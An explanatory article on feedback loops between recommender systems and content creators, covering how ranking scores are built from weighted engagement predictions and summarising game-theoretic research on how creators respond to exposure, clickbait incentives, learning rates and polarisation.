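# Feedback loops between recommender systems and the content that creators produce

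## What is a recommender system, and where are its feedback loops?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items from a large collection for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. The items can be films, songs, products, news stories or short videos. Netflix uses one to arrange its rows of films, Amazon to suggest products, and TikTok to choose almost everything in its main feed. Creators are the people and organizations that make the items, from teenagers filming dances to newspapers posting articles.

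Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) recount in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that the earliest recommender systems helped people cope with the flood of articles and songs they received over email lists. Amazon began using recommendations on a large scale in the late 1990s with a simple rule (customers who bought this also bought that), and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted them later, in the 2010s, according to Arvind Narayanan (2023) in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Before that, a Twitter user mostly saw whatever the accounts they followed had posted or shared, newest first. This became less workable because there were so many posts. By 2016 Instagram's users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, so the order of the feed determined which 30% they saw.

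A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data or items that later determine its outputs. Recommender systems are part of several such loops, which people often lump together as "the algorithm". Following a single request through the system makes it easier to see where each loop closes.

### One request, start to finish

Suppose a woman opens a short-video app. The app may hold billions of videos, far too many to examine while she waits, so the system first narrows them to a set of candidates with a method that has to be fast but need not be very accurate. The standard tool is a two-tower model. One neural network turns her history into a list of numbers, p, and another turns each video into a list of the same length, q. The system measures the match between them with the dot product p·q, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It fetches the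 videos with the highest matches, then filters out duplicates, videos she has already seen and videos from accounts she has blocked.

The number of posts that pass the first selection varies. Narayanan puts it at a few hundred. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes a lightweight model that picks about 700. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* (2026) describes three stages: retrieval, early-stage ranking and late-stage ranking.

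A heavier model then predicts what she would do with each remaining candidate. Narayanan describes the model as basing its predictions on what people like her did when the feed showed them similar videos. It outputs a separate number for each prediction. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a walk-through of the published code of X (formerly Twitter), reports that X's model makes about sixty predictions for every post, including the chance of a like, a reply, a block or a report, and how many seconds the viewer will spend looking. On YouTube, the most important prediction is expected watch time.

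Next, the system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the products. The total is the ranking score, which the system uses to order the candidates. After some adjustments, the app shows her the top of the list. On X, the system scores a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 and shows 35.

A user watches the first recommended video to the end, swipes past the second after two seconds and comments on the third. The system logs all of it. Companies rely on these records more than on explicit ratings because they have far more of them. Narayanan estimates that one person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on over half a million videos. The company later retrains its models on the enlarged log, so they make slightly different predictions the next time she requests videos. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI coevolution* that outsiders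 do not know how often platforms retrain their models.

Narayanan based his 2023 outline partly on leaked Facebook documents, and it has held up well. X's (2026) description of its For You feed, published in May, lists the same stages in the same order. X's engineers write that they have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most heuristics, and that the system now relies mainly on a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots). It still computes the weighted sum right after the transformer. Published code is limited evidence, however. The researchers in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought X's January release did little to help anyone understand how the platform works.

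### Two videos and three weights

Much of what creators respond to depends on the weights, so a worked example is useful. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists several of X's weights, including 0.5 for a like, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for copying the post's link to share it. The example applies these three weights to two imaginary videos, a lesson on baking bread and a rant about a football referee. The probabilities below are invented and higher than is realistic, since users on most platforms engage with less than 1% of what the feed recommends.

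| Video | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a copied link | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread lesson | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Referee rant | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

With X's weights, the bread lesson scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.010 = 0.35 and the rant scores 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.33, so the lesson ranks first. If the reply weight doubles to 10 while the videos, the viewer and the model's predictions stay the same, the rant scores 0.58 and the lesson 0.40, so the rant ranks first. The order changes when the reply weight passes 5.5.

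Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of times people have taken it. On X, the weight against reports is 234 and the weight for likes is 0.5, which led to a mistaken claim that one report cancels 468 likes. The probability that a given viewer will report a post is normally tiny, and a rare action needs a large weight to affect the total at all.

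Engineers at the platforms set the weights. On X, the weights are constants in a configuration file. X's engineers recently added a bonus of 15 to the reply weight for original posts between two users who follow each other, so a likely reply to a friend counts four times as much as a likely reply to a stranger. Facebook's engineers once weighted a reshare at 30 times a like, under a 2018 formula that the company called "meaningful social interactions". They later realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 they cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Narayanan notes in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) that platforms adjust their weights frequently.

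### A predictor inside a hand-tuned system

The ranking model learns to make predictions through supervised learning, which means training a model to predict recorded outcomes, one example at a time. Each example describes one occasion when a video was shown to a user, including the time of day and what the user did. The training procedure compares the model's predicted chance of a reply with what happened (1 for a reply, 0 for none) and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. If one in twenty viewers of a certain kind replies to a certain kind of video, a well-trained model outputs 0.05. Because the model is trained to predict replies accurately, any pressure towards more replies comes from the next step, where the system sorts videos by a score that gives replies a lot of weight.

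Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy, the rule by which a system uses what it knows about a user to choose items, to maximise the total reward over a sequence of actions and their consequences. If the reward is minutes watched, the policy might pass over the video likely to be watched longest now in favour of one that leads to more viewing later in the evening. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, regard the approach as promising but "largely experimental", and not yet widely used in products.

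Neither method, as engineers usually apply it, accounts for creators who change what they make after seeing how their earlier work performed. Dean and colleagues observe that two-tower models treat content and users' tastes as fixed. Most simulators that researchers use to train reinforcement learning policies also treat the available content as fixed.

Companies ultimately want revenue and loyal users, but these give almost no usable signal about a single choice at a single moment. Engineers therefore train models to predict engagement, which is measured user activity such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Engagement data arrives within seconds and is attached to a particular item. Engineers then correct by hand where they think engagement misleads. X's published code contains many such corrections. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps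 43.75%, and later ones keep less, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%. The code can also lift one eligible post from a small account to around the fifteenth slot, so that it has some chance of an audience.

Retention, meaning whether and how soon a user comes back to the service, is closer to what keeps a company in business, but it is much harder to trace to a cause. Someone who quits an app after six months has seen thousands of videos and many software changes, any of which might be the reason. For creators, the main quantity is exposure, the number of times the system shows their items to users. Exposure is extremely uneven, even within one account. Narayanan cites a 2022 paper on TikTok in which an account's most viewed video was on average 64 times as popular as its median one.

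Companies use A/B tests, or randomised comparisons, to find out whether a change to the system helps. One random group of users gets the new version, while another stays on the incumbent, the version that currently serves most users. The company then compares, for example, how many people in each group open the app on a given day. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be chance suggests that the change caused it, though some biases remain and matter more once creators also react. Most tests are short, which can make their results misleading. In a year-long Facebook test, sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over the full year.

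### Three loops

The system has three fairly distinct feedback loops. One runs through the training data, one through the creators and one through the company's engineers.

Pedreschi and colleagues centre their account on the training loop, in which users' choices become the data for the next round of training and the retrained system then influences their next choices. Suppose the woman on the bus watches two bicycle repair videos to the end, and the system logs two completed views. After retraining, the model predicts that she, and people with histories like hers, will finish more repair videos, so the feed shows her more of them in place of cookery videos. She can't finish cookery videos she isn't shown, so the next log contains plenty of evidence about her interest in bicycles and almost none about her interest in cookery. De Pasquale and colleagues list this problem as exposure bias,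 where a missing response may mean that the user had no interest in an item or only that the system never showed it to her.

In the creator loop, the items change. Facebook's weights in the first half of 2020 put comments far above any other interaction, so posts likely to draw comments ranked higher. Divisive posts reliably draw comments, and a former social media producer at Fox News described posting divisive material on purpose for that reason. A publisher that sees such posts reach more people has a motive to make more of them. The new posts join the pool of candidates, the system ranks them highly too, and other publishers can see what works. Narayanan thinks the 2020 weights probably had this effect, though he had no internal documents that could settle it. This loop would continue even if nobody retrained the model, because creators react to the ranking and so change what the system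 has to rank.

In the version loop, engineers decide how to change the recommender system based on measurements of how users respond to it. In early 2021, Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained models on the answers, and pushed down posts the models classed as bad. The first version reduced the reach of objectionable posts, as intended, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook released a weaker version instead. That choice affected what users saw next and the figures engineers could use to judge their next idea.

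The loops can also trigger one another. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Creators found that lurid thumbnails won clicks, the thumbnails spread widely, and YouTube's engineers switched to ranking by watch time. That changed both what creators aimed for and what counted as success in the training data. The complaint that "the algorithm learned to reward clickbait" could refer to a model fitted to past clicks, creators who worked out what gets recommended, or a company that kept whichever version scored best in its tests, and each would need a different remedy.

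Several questions remain open. What do creators make when their reach depends on a ranking score, and how does the ranking change once the system learns from what they made? How strongly do creators on real platforms respond? Do companies train recommender systems to bring users back, and does an engagement objective reward changing people's tastes as well as serving them? Does the whole arrangement of software, creators and engineers adapt to keep itself in use, in any sense stronger than that companies keep the versions people return to? Is the arrangement an agent, a system whose behaviour counts as action directed at goals? If it is fair to call it an optimiser, a process that searches for or steers towards states that score highly on some measure, does that imply anything about agency?

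## What do creators make when their reach depends on a ranking score?

Economists and computer scientists often study the feedback loop between recommender systems and creators with models in which creators compete for exposure while the ranking rule and the users stay fixed. They look for an equilibrium, a state in which no creator can gain by changing only their own content. Because the rule is fixed, whatever creators make at an equilibrium is what the rule rewards them for making. Rules that learn from creators' new work raise further problems.

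### Exposure games

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, call their model an exposure game. The players are n creators. Each makes one item, which the model represents as a list of numbers, s, like the list a two-tower model computes for a video. Each user is a list of the same length, c. An item's score for a user is the dot product c·s, and the chance that the user sees creator i's item is

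p_i(c) = exp(c·s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(c·s_j / τ)

This formula is called a softmax, and its temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Suppose two videos score 0.9 and 0.7 for some user. At a temperature of 0.1, the user sees the first video 88% of the time, and at a temperature of 1, only 55% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of seeing the higher-scoring video approaches 100%. The randomness can represent exploration, where a system tries out items whose appeal is uncertain, or users who scroll past the top item. A creator's payoff is p_i averaged over all users. The payoffs add up to 1, so one creator can gain exposure only if others lose it.

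Hron and colleagues let creators point their list of numbers in any direction but fix its length at 1, because otherwise a creator could raise their scores without limit by making the numbers bigger. The direction roughly represents the video's subject and style. In this game, videos differ in which people they suit but not in quality.

An equilibrium always exists if creators can randomise, choosing among several items with fixed odds. (Uploading different kinds of video in fixed proportions is equivalent.) If each creator must commit to a single item, there may be no equilibrium. This happens, for example, when three equally large groups of users sit 120 degrees apart on a circle, there are two creators, and the temperature is zero. Wherever one creator stands, the other can win two-thirds of the exposure by standing between the two groups farther from the first. They can't both have two-thirds,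 so at least one of them always has a reason to move.

Whether creators ever settle on what to make can depend on how the system computes the lists of numbers that represent users and content. Some systems use non-negative factorisation, which allows no negative numbers. With two numbers per list, all users then lie within a quarter of the circle, and two competing creators face the same problem as two shops choosing where to open on a single street. Both settle on the median user. With three numbers per list, creators may never settle, even without negative numbers. An engineer who chose between these methods for their accuracy would probably not expect the choice to affect creators in this way.

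Temperature matters at least as much. When a creator shifts an item towards a user's tastes, the gain in exposure is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the user sees the item. The gain is therefore largest when p is one half. At a high temperature, every p is close to 1/n, where n is the number of competing items, so all users count about equally and the best direction for an item is that of the average user. Hron and colleagues prove that at a high enough temperature, it is an approximate equilibrium for all creators to make the same item, aimed at that average. At a low temperature, users who are almost certain to see the item, or almost certain not to, hardly matter, and creators concentrate on the users in between. In small examples, creators place themselves between a group of users and the nearest rival.

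In the exposure game, heavy exploration means that the system keeps showing other people's videos to a niche creator's natural audience, so the niche stops being worth serving. Exploration is usually meant to do the opposite and give unusual items a chance. At very high temperatures, however, every item gets nearly the same exposure regardless of content, so creators have little to lose by making what they themselves like instead of catering to the average user.

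### An audit with simulated creators

Platforms can't easily A/B test how a new algorithm will affect creators. Creators take time to adapt, and assigning them to different versions would limit each one's work to part of the audience. Hron and colleagues instead propose an audit before launch. The platform fits the new recommender system to its data, lets simulated creators compete under it, and looks at what they end up making.

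The researchers used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings from 943 users, and data from 13,698 users of the music service LastFM. They fitted two kinds of matrix factorisation, a standard technique that learns a list of numbers for each user and item from past ratings. Only one kind allowed negative numbers. They then moved 10 or 100 simulated creators in small steps, each towards more exposure, until the creators stopped moving.

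At a temperature of 1, the creators bunched together on both datasets, regardless of how many creators there were or how long the lists of numbers were. At lower temperatures they formed only small clusters. The audit also covered gender. About 71% of MovieLens users are men, and with lists of 50 numbers instead of 3, the simulated creators' items leaned further towards what the model predicted men would like. This lean was stronger with the non-negative method. On LastFM, longer lists moved the items closer to the existing work of male artists. A more detailed model allows finer targeting, which favoured the majority in these datasets.

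The audit took tastes from real ratings but used imaginary creators, and its search could stop at points where small changes wouldn't benefit a creator but larger ones might. The model also assumes that creators know every user's tastes and can place an item exactly where they want. A YouTuber relies on view counts, audience demographics and trial and error. Hron and colleagues think this makes the assumption imperfect but not unreasonable for popular creators who earn their living from views. The assumption seems fair for comparing two algorithms, but much less so for forecasting what a platform's creators will do.

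### When creators specialise

In an exposure game, a creator can change a video's subject but not its quality. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) adds quality and the cost of producing it. A creator again picks a list of numbers, p, which must be nonnegative. The direction of p is the item's genre, and the length of p, ‖p‖, is the item's quality. Making the item costs ‖p‖^β, where β is at least 1, and a higher β makes the cost rise faster with quality. The system always shows each user the item whose dot product with that user's vector is highest, and a creator's profit is the number of users won minus the cost.

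No equilibrium exists here in which each creator always makes the same item. If two creators tie for a user, either can win that user with a tiny improvement. If nobody ties, a winner can cut quality slightly, keep the same users and save money. Creators therefore randomise what they make. In the simplest case, with one user, they randomise quality so that an item of quality q wins with probability q^β. The item also costs q^β to make, so the expected profit is zero at every quality they might choose.

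Whether creators all work in one genre depends on how expensive it is to please everyone at once. Take one user who cares only about comedy and another who cares only about drama, and measure length in the ordinary way, as the square root of the sum of squares. A pure comedy worth 1 to the first user has length 1 and costs 1. An item worth 1 to both users has length √2 and costs 2^(β/2). Two separate items cost 2 between them, so the combined item is cheaper if β is below 2 and more expensive if β is above 2. The creators' behaviour changes at exactly that point. More generally, for two equally large groups of users whose tastes stand at an angle θ to each other, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that creators specialise once β exceeds

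β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

The threshold is 2 when the groups' tastes have nothing in common and 4 when the angle between their tastes is 60 degrees. It grows without limit as their tastes become more alike. The formula does not include the number of creators, so in this model crowding alone does not push creators into niches.

Below the threshold, all creators work in the genre that maximises the product of the users' values. This genre is a compromise that offers every user something, since an item worth nothing to one user makes the product zero. Above the threshold, creators spread over infinitely many blends of comedy and drama, because none of them knows what the others will make. Two distinct genres appear only in the limit of infinitely many creators.

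Specialising also reduces competition. When all creators work in a single genre, they raise quality until none of them expects a profit. With two creators and the comedy and drama users, each creator expects a profit of 1 − 2/β in one equilibrium above the threshold, which is half the value of one user when β is 4. Users may get items closer to their tastes but of lower quality, and Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open whether users gain overall.

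The results depend heavily on the cost function. If a creator's costs depended only on the largest number in their list, adding drama to a comedy would cost nothing until drama became the largest number, and an equilibrium with one genre would exist at any β. In the MovieLens data, longer lists generally lowered the estimated threshold, which suggests that engineers can encourage specialisation just by using longer lists in their model. But the ratings don't include production costs, so this exercise can't show which side of the threshold a real platform is on.

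*Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) changes the creators' reward to engagement, which is the chance of being shown multiplied by how well the item matches the user. Each creator divides up to one unit of effort among a set of features. These features come from matrix factorisation and need not correspond to recognisable genres. At any equilibrium, each creator puts all their effort into a single feature.

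Creators concentrate on a single feature because a better match to users' tastes increases both an item's exposure and the engagement it gets each time it appears. The payoff therefore rises faster as the match improves, so a mixed item has a lower payoff than the best single-feature item among its components. The proof assumes that every user has at least a little interest in every feature, that users' tastes vary enough and, for the softmax rule, that the number of rivals is reasonably large. It also assumes that an item's feature shares add up to a fixed total, which makes every mixed item an average of single-feature ones.

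Creators still have to choose which feature to pick. Suppose 60 users want only cookery, 40 want only football, and the system gives matching items equal exposure. Ten creators then split into six making cookery and four making football, and each gets ten users' worth of engagement. A cookery creator who switched to football would share the 40 football users with four others and get only eight users' worth.

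For more realistic tastes, Acharya and colleagues ran 360 versions of the game on MovieLens, letting creators take turns to switch to their best feature. At temperatures from 0.1 to 100, play settled down every time, and at 0.01 it did so 342 times. In a typical game with 100 creators and 15 features, the creators crowded onto one feature at a temperature of 100, started to spread out at around 10, and were most spread out at 0.01. Data on music from Amazon and on clothing rentals gave similar results. (Hron and colleagues scale their lists differently, so the temperatures in the two papers aren't comparable.)

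Users also did better at low temperatures, and Acharya and colleagues take this as an argument for less randomness. The argument is weaker than it looks because total user payoff and total creator payoff are equal by definition in their model, so it cannot represent a video that benefits its creator but harms its viewers.

Both studies of temperature find that randomness makes creators' content more similar. But Jagadeesan and colleagues' rule has no randomness, and their creators still converge on one genre when an item with broad appeal is cheap enough to make. Lowering the temperature therefore may not produce variety on a platform where one kind of video can please nearly everyone at little extra cost.

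These models also treat the score as an accurate measure of what users want. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) drops that assumption. The platform estimates users' tastes from noisy data, and creators compete on how well their content matches those estimates, but users benefit according to their true tastes. A systematic error can then harm users twice, first when the system picks the wrong items and again when creators make more of them. The paper concludes that reducing such bias raises welfare.

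### Clickbait and quality

The gap between the score and the user's interest can be much wider when the score measures engagement. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can put effort into quality, which users like, or into tricks such as misleading thumbnails, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Users differ in how well they tolerate tricks, and they leave if an item is worth less to them than doing something else. The system shows each user the highest-scoring item that the user would accept.

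In a simple example, one creator has a budget of 6 to spend on quality, q, at 2 per unit and tricks, t, at 1 per unit. Engagement is q + t, the value to the user is q − t, and users leave if q is less than t.

If the system ranks by engagement, the creator wants the largest q + t that the budget allows. One unit of budget buys a full unit of engagement through tricks but only half a unit through quality, so the creator adds tricks until t equals q. More tricks would drive users away unless the creator also added quality. One unit of each costs 3, so the budget of 6 buys q = t = 2. If the system ranks by quality, tricks waste money, so the creator makes q = 3 and t = 0.

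| Ranking rule | Budget | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By quality | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| By engagement | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| By quality | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| By engagement | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

When ranking switches from quality to engagement, the video's value to users falls from 3 to 0, but it is still just good enough to keep them watching.

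Suppose instead that the first two videos in the table already existed and nobody could make another. Ranking by engagement would choose the second, which has an engagement of 4 against the first's 3, and no other rule could get more engagement from those two videos. The same is true of any fixed library, because the rule always picks the most engaging acceptable item. An engineer who compares rules on existing videos will therefore always find that engagement ranking scores highest on engagement, but this comparison omits the rule's effect on which videos exist next year.

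In the example, engagement ranking still produces more engagement than quality ranking after the creator has responded. Immorlica and colleagues prove that it always produces at least as much when users are all alike. When users differ enough in their tolerance for tricks, it can produce less.

Suppose an audience has ten equally large groups of users, ranging from very strict to very tolerant of tricks, and videos are ranked by engagement. A video with enough tricks to win the tolerant users drives the strict ones away, while a video mild enough for the strict users loses the tolerant ones to videos with more tricks. A creator can hope to win only about one group, a tenth of the audience, which doesn't justify much effort. Under quality ranking, the best video wins all ten groups, so creators have reason to put in far more effort. In one case analyzed by Immorlica and colleagues, where tricks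 take no effort and there are N well-separated groups, the average quality that users consume is at most 1/N under engagement ranking and 2/3 under quality ranking. Low quality also limits how many tricks a creator can use without losing users. If there are enough groups and their tolerance is low enough, total engagement is also lower under engagement ranking.

Platforms usually can't observe quality directly, so ranking by quality is an idealised comparison. Random recommendation is easier to carry out, and it too can leave users better off than engagement ranking. Suppose users place some positive value on a plain video that took no effort. If the system picks acceptable videos at random, creators have no reason to add anything, and users get the plain video. Under engagement ranking, creators compete by adding tricks until most or all of that value is gone. Immorlica and colleagues prove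 that when users are all alike and value the plain video, they are always worse off under engagement ranking. If even a plain video has no value, as in the example above, users get nothing of value under either rule. With two kinds of user, either rule can be better for users.

Making tricks harder can lower quality. If tricks in the example cost 1.5 a unit instead of 1, a matched pair costs 3.5 and the creator can afford only about 1.7 of each, so quality falls. If tricks were free, quality would rise to 3. The creator needs tricks to compete, so expensive tricks use up money that could have gone into quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that publishing the ranking formula, as Twitter did, may improve quality, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game it.

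The example gives two reasons to be wary of this advice. First, when tricks cost nothing, the creator makes q = 3 but also t = 3, so the user still gets no value. Second, raising the cost of tricks lowers quality only while tricks cost less than quality. Once tricks cost more than 2 a unit, the creator stops using them and makes q = 3 and t = 0, which is the best result for the user. A platform that could make tricks very costly would do better to try that than to lower their cost.

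The model also predicts that better videos contain more tricks. Under engagement ranking, a creator with a budget of 12 instead of 6 doubles both quality and tricks. In the full model, creators randomise how much they spend, so the platform carries both cheap and expensive videos, and the expensive ones have at least as much quality and at least as many tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for the case where users are all alike and tricks cost something. When users differ in their tolerance for tricks, the pattern holds among videos aimed at the same group but not necessarily across the whole platform.

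They looked for the correlation in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had judged the top tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They used the number of likes as a measure of quality, and how angry the author seemed, on a scale from 0 to 4, as a measure of tricks. The rank correlation was 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, where it was almost zero for non-political tweets. These results fit the model's prediction, but the correlations are weak, and likes are a doubtful measure of quality because they are themselves a form of engagement. If angry tweets attract more likes, the same correlation would appear even if creators never traded quality against tricks, so the data are a poor test of the model.

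### Rewarding effort

Ranking by engagement invites tricks, but ignoring viewers' reactions and showing them whatever is relevant to their interests also fails. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) explains why, using a model in which an item's quality is the creator's ability multiplied by effort. Creators prefer to make less effort, but they benefit from having an audience, whether through sponsorship or personal satisfaction. If the system shows viewers everything in their favourite category regardless of quality, a creator gets the same audience with or without effort. Creators therefore stop trying, quality collapses and viewers leave.

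A minimum quality for exposure restores part of the incentive. Suppose an audience is worth 10 to a creator and the system shows only items of quality 12 or higher. A creator of ability 3 reaches the threshold with an effort of 4, and a creator of ability 2 with an effort of 6, so both gain. A creator of ability 1 would need an effort of 12, more than the audience is worth, and gives up. No creator exceeds quality 12, because extra quality brings no extra viewers.

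The platform can get higher-quality items from the most able creators by adding a second threshold. Suppose it also shows items with a quality of at least 24 to people outside the category, and this larger audience is worth 15. The creator of ability 3 can reach 24 with an effort of 8 and keep 7, which is more than the 6 they would keep by stopping at 12. The creator of ability 2 would keep only 3 instead of 4, so they stay at the lower threshold. Viewers in the category get a video twice as good as before, but the platform also shows it to people outside the category who have no interest in it.

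Chen and colleagues prove that a platform seeking the most advertising revenue will show people some items that aren't worth their attention, because the exposure motivates creators. They call these recommendations attention subsidies. The best rule for such a platform also creates what they call an attention cliff, where creators below a certain ability get no audience and those just above it get a substantial one. *Digital Content Creation*, a paper in *Management Science*, reaches a similar conclusion for platforms that share advertising revenue with creators. Recommending less than ideal matches can motivate better work, and the platform, consumers and creators may all benefit.

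These results assume that viewers can't skip a poor match without first spending attention on it, and that creators value attention from people outside their category. In Chen and colleagues' main model, creators value all attention equally, although the researchers argue that the subsidies can persist if outside attention is worth somewhat less. But a football channel that earns its money by selling boots might care very little about attention from cooking fans.

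Platforms can also reward quality by rank instead of setting a threshold. Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, study rules that give a fixed share of exposure to the best item, another to the second best, and so on. Whenever the shares differ, creators have to randomise the quality they produce, as in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model. If there are three creators, each with a production cost of q² for quality q, and the system shows only the top item, the paper's formulas give an average quality of 0.75 for what users see and 0.50 for all uploads. If the system splits exposure equally between the top two items, the average falls to about 0.62 for what users see but rises to about 0.56 for all uploads.

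Showing only the top item always maximizes the quality that users see. When the effort required rises faster than quality, as it does here, splitting exposure equally among all but the last-ranked item maximizes the average quality of uploads. A platform that cares about both may give the first place the largest share, the middle places equal shares and the last place nothing. The last place must get nothing because a guaranteed share would weaken creators' incentive to compete. If every place got an equal share, creators would make no effort, as under pure relevance ranking.

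Thresholds and ranks both require the platform to measure quality. Chen and colleagues assume that it can, and compare this to the way platforms show new items to small test audiences and judge them by engagement. But a creator can raise engagement with tricks. Suppose the platform in the clickbait example set a minimum of 3 and could measure only q + t. The creator could reach the minimum with q = 3, which would use the whole budget of 6, or with q = 1.5 and t = 1.5, which would use 4.5. The creator would have every reason to choose the second option.

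## What happens when the ranking system learns from what creators make?

When the ranking rule stays fixed, creators only have to work out what it rewards. But platforms retrain their systems on creators' recent posts, so today's video also affects how the system ranks the next one. Users' tastes also change, partly in response to what they watch. Models that let several of these factors change at once are harder to solve than the equilibrium models above, so researchers rely more on simulation.

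### Slow learning discourages effort

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026) study a system that must pick a creator for each user based only on creators' earlier items, because the quality of their new items is not yet known. They consider versions of Hedge and EXP3, two standard methods for learning from such a record.

For each creator j, Hedge adds up how well j's past items match the current user's tastes. If that total is S_j, the system recommends creator j with probability

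exp(η S_j) / Σ_k exp(η S_k)

except for a small share of recommendations that it makes at random. The learning rate, η, sets how strongly the record counts. Suppose two creators have totals of 10 and 8. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first gets 73% of the recommendations, and with a rate of 0.1, only 55%.

Hedge requires a score for every creator's latest item, including the items nobody saw. EXP3 works when the system observes only the response to the item it showed. In its simplest form, EXP3 divides that response by the chance of showing the item. If a creator had a 25% chance of being shown and the item scored 0.8, EXP3 adds 3.2 to that creator's total. It adds nothing in rounds when it shows someone else. Over many rounds, these additions average to about what the creator's items would have scored if all of them had been shown.

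Suppose an item of quality q costs q² to make, a recommendation is worth 1 to its creator, and creators value each round 90% as much as the one before it. Making an item of quality q instead of quality 0 adds at most q to the creator's total, which raises their chance of a recommendation in any later round by at most ηq. Together, the later rounds are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 times as much as the current one, so the higher quality earns the creator at most 9ηq. Since it costs q², no creator will choose a quality above 9η.

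Engineers who use these methods normally shrink the learning rate in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, so that a few lucky results don't sway the system. If η is exactly 1/√t, the limit on quality is 0.9 after 100 rounds, 0.09 after 10,000 and 0.009 after a million. Hu and colleagues prove that when the learning rate shrinks like this, effort approaches zero at every equilibrium under both methods. The benefit to users can't exceed the quality of the items, so it approaches zero too. Shrinking the learning rate is sensible when each creator's quality is fixed, but when creators choose how much effort to make, it removes their incentive to make any.

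Real platforms are unlikely to run these exact algorithms. They also often show a new video to a small test audience first, so a good video can be rewarded within hours, which shortens the delay that the result depends on. More generally, creators need to see their effort rewarded fairly soon.

Raising the learning rate to fix this may leave the game without a simple equilibrium in which all creators behave alike. Hu and colleagues instead propose that the system run Hedge as before but permanently stop recommending any creator whose quality ever falls below a threshold.

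With ten creators and the same costs as above, the highest threshold that works is just under 0.3. At exactly 0.3, a creator who meets the threshold spends 0.09 a round and gets a tenth of the recommendations, worth 0.10, which leaves a profit of 0.01. Slacking for one round saves 0.09 but forfeits all later profits, which are also worth 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 today. A slightly lower threshold therefore keeps everyone working until the last round, when there are no later profits to lose. With a higher threshold, creators do better by slacking and accepting the punishment.

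The threshold has to fall as the number of creators grows, because each one gets a smaller share of the audience. With 1,000 creators, it would be about 0.03. A second version therefore gives each creator a separate target and assigns users according to those targets. One creator might cater to bakers and another to football fans. The welfare this version guarantees to users does not shrink as more creators join.

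Both rules assume that the system can measure the true quality of every item. A real platform has only the responses to what it recommends, so one misjudged video could end a good creator's career. Extending the rules to such systems remains an open problem.

### Creators who follow their audience

Effort is only one thing that can drift. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, model changes in what creators make and what users like. Each user is a list of numbers, u, and each creator another, v, all of length 1. In each round, the system shows every user one creator, and then both sides change:

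u becomes u + η_u · f · v, rescaled to length 1

v becomes v + η_c · (average of g · u over the users who saw v), rescaled to length 1

The rates η_u and η_c set how fast users and creators change. The numbers f and g have the same sign as the dot product of u and v, which is positive if the user likes the creator's work and negative if the user dislikes it. Users therefore move towards work they like and away from work they dislike. Creators move towards viewers who liked their work and away from those who didn't.

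Suppose creator A and users 1 and 2 start at one point on a circle, and creator B and users 3 and 4 start at another, 60 degrees away. Let f and g be 1 for a like and −1 for a dislike, with rates of 0.4 for users and 0.2 for creators. If the system shows everyone their own group's creator, no one moves. Suppose instead that it explores in the first and third rounds by showing creator B to user 2 and creator A to user 3.

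| Round | Who sees creator A | Who sees creator B | Angle between A and B, starting at 60° | Angle between A and B, starting at 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Users 1 and 3 | Users 2 and 4 | 51° | 129° |
| 2 | Users 1 and 2 | Users 3 and 4 | 50° | 130° |
| 3 | Users 1 and 3 | Users 2 and 4 | 44° | 136° |

In the first round, user 2 likes B's work and moves 16 degrees towards it. Creator A, who now has user 3 in the audience and gets a good response, moves about 4 degrees towards B, and creator B moves the same amount towards A. If the groups start 120 degrees apart, the same swaps produce dislikes, and everyone moves away by the same amounts. Further swaps move the creators together in the first case and to opposite sides of the circle in the second.

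Lin and colleagues define the system as polarised when every user and creator is close to some point c or to its opposite, −c. This definition includes the case where everyone ends up at c, which most people would call consensus. They prove that if every creator always has some minimum chance of reaching every user, and neither users nor creators change too fast, the system will polarise from almost any starting point.

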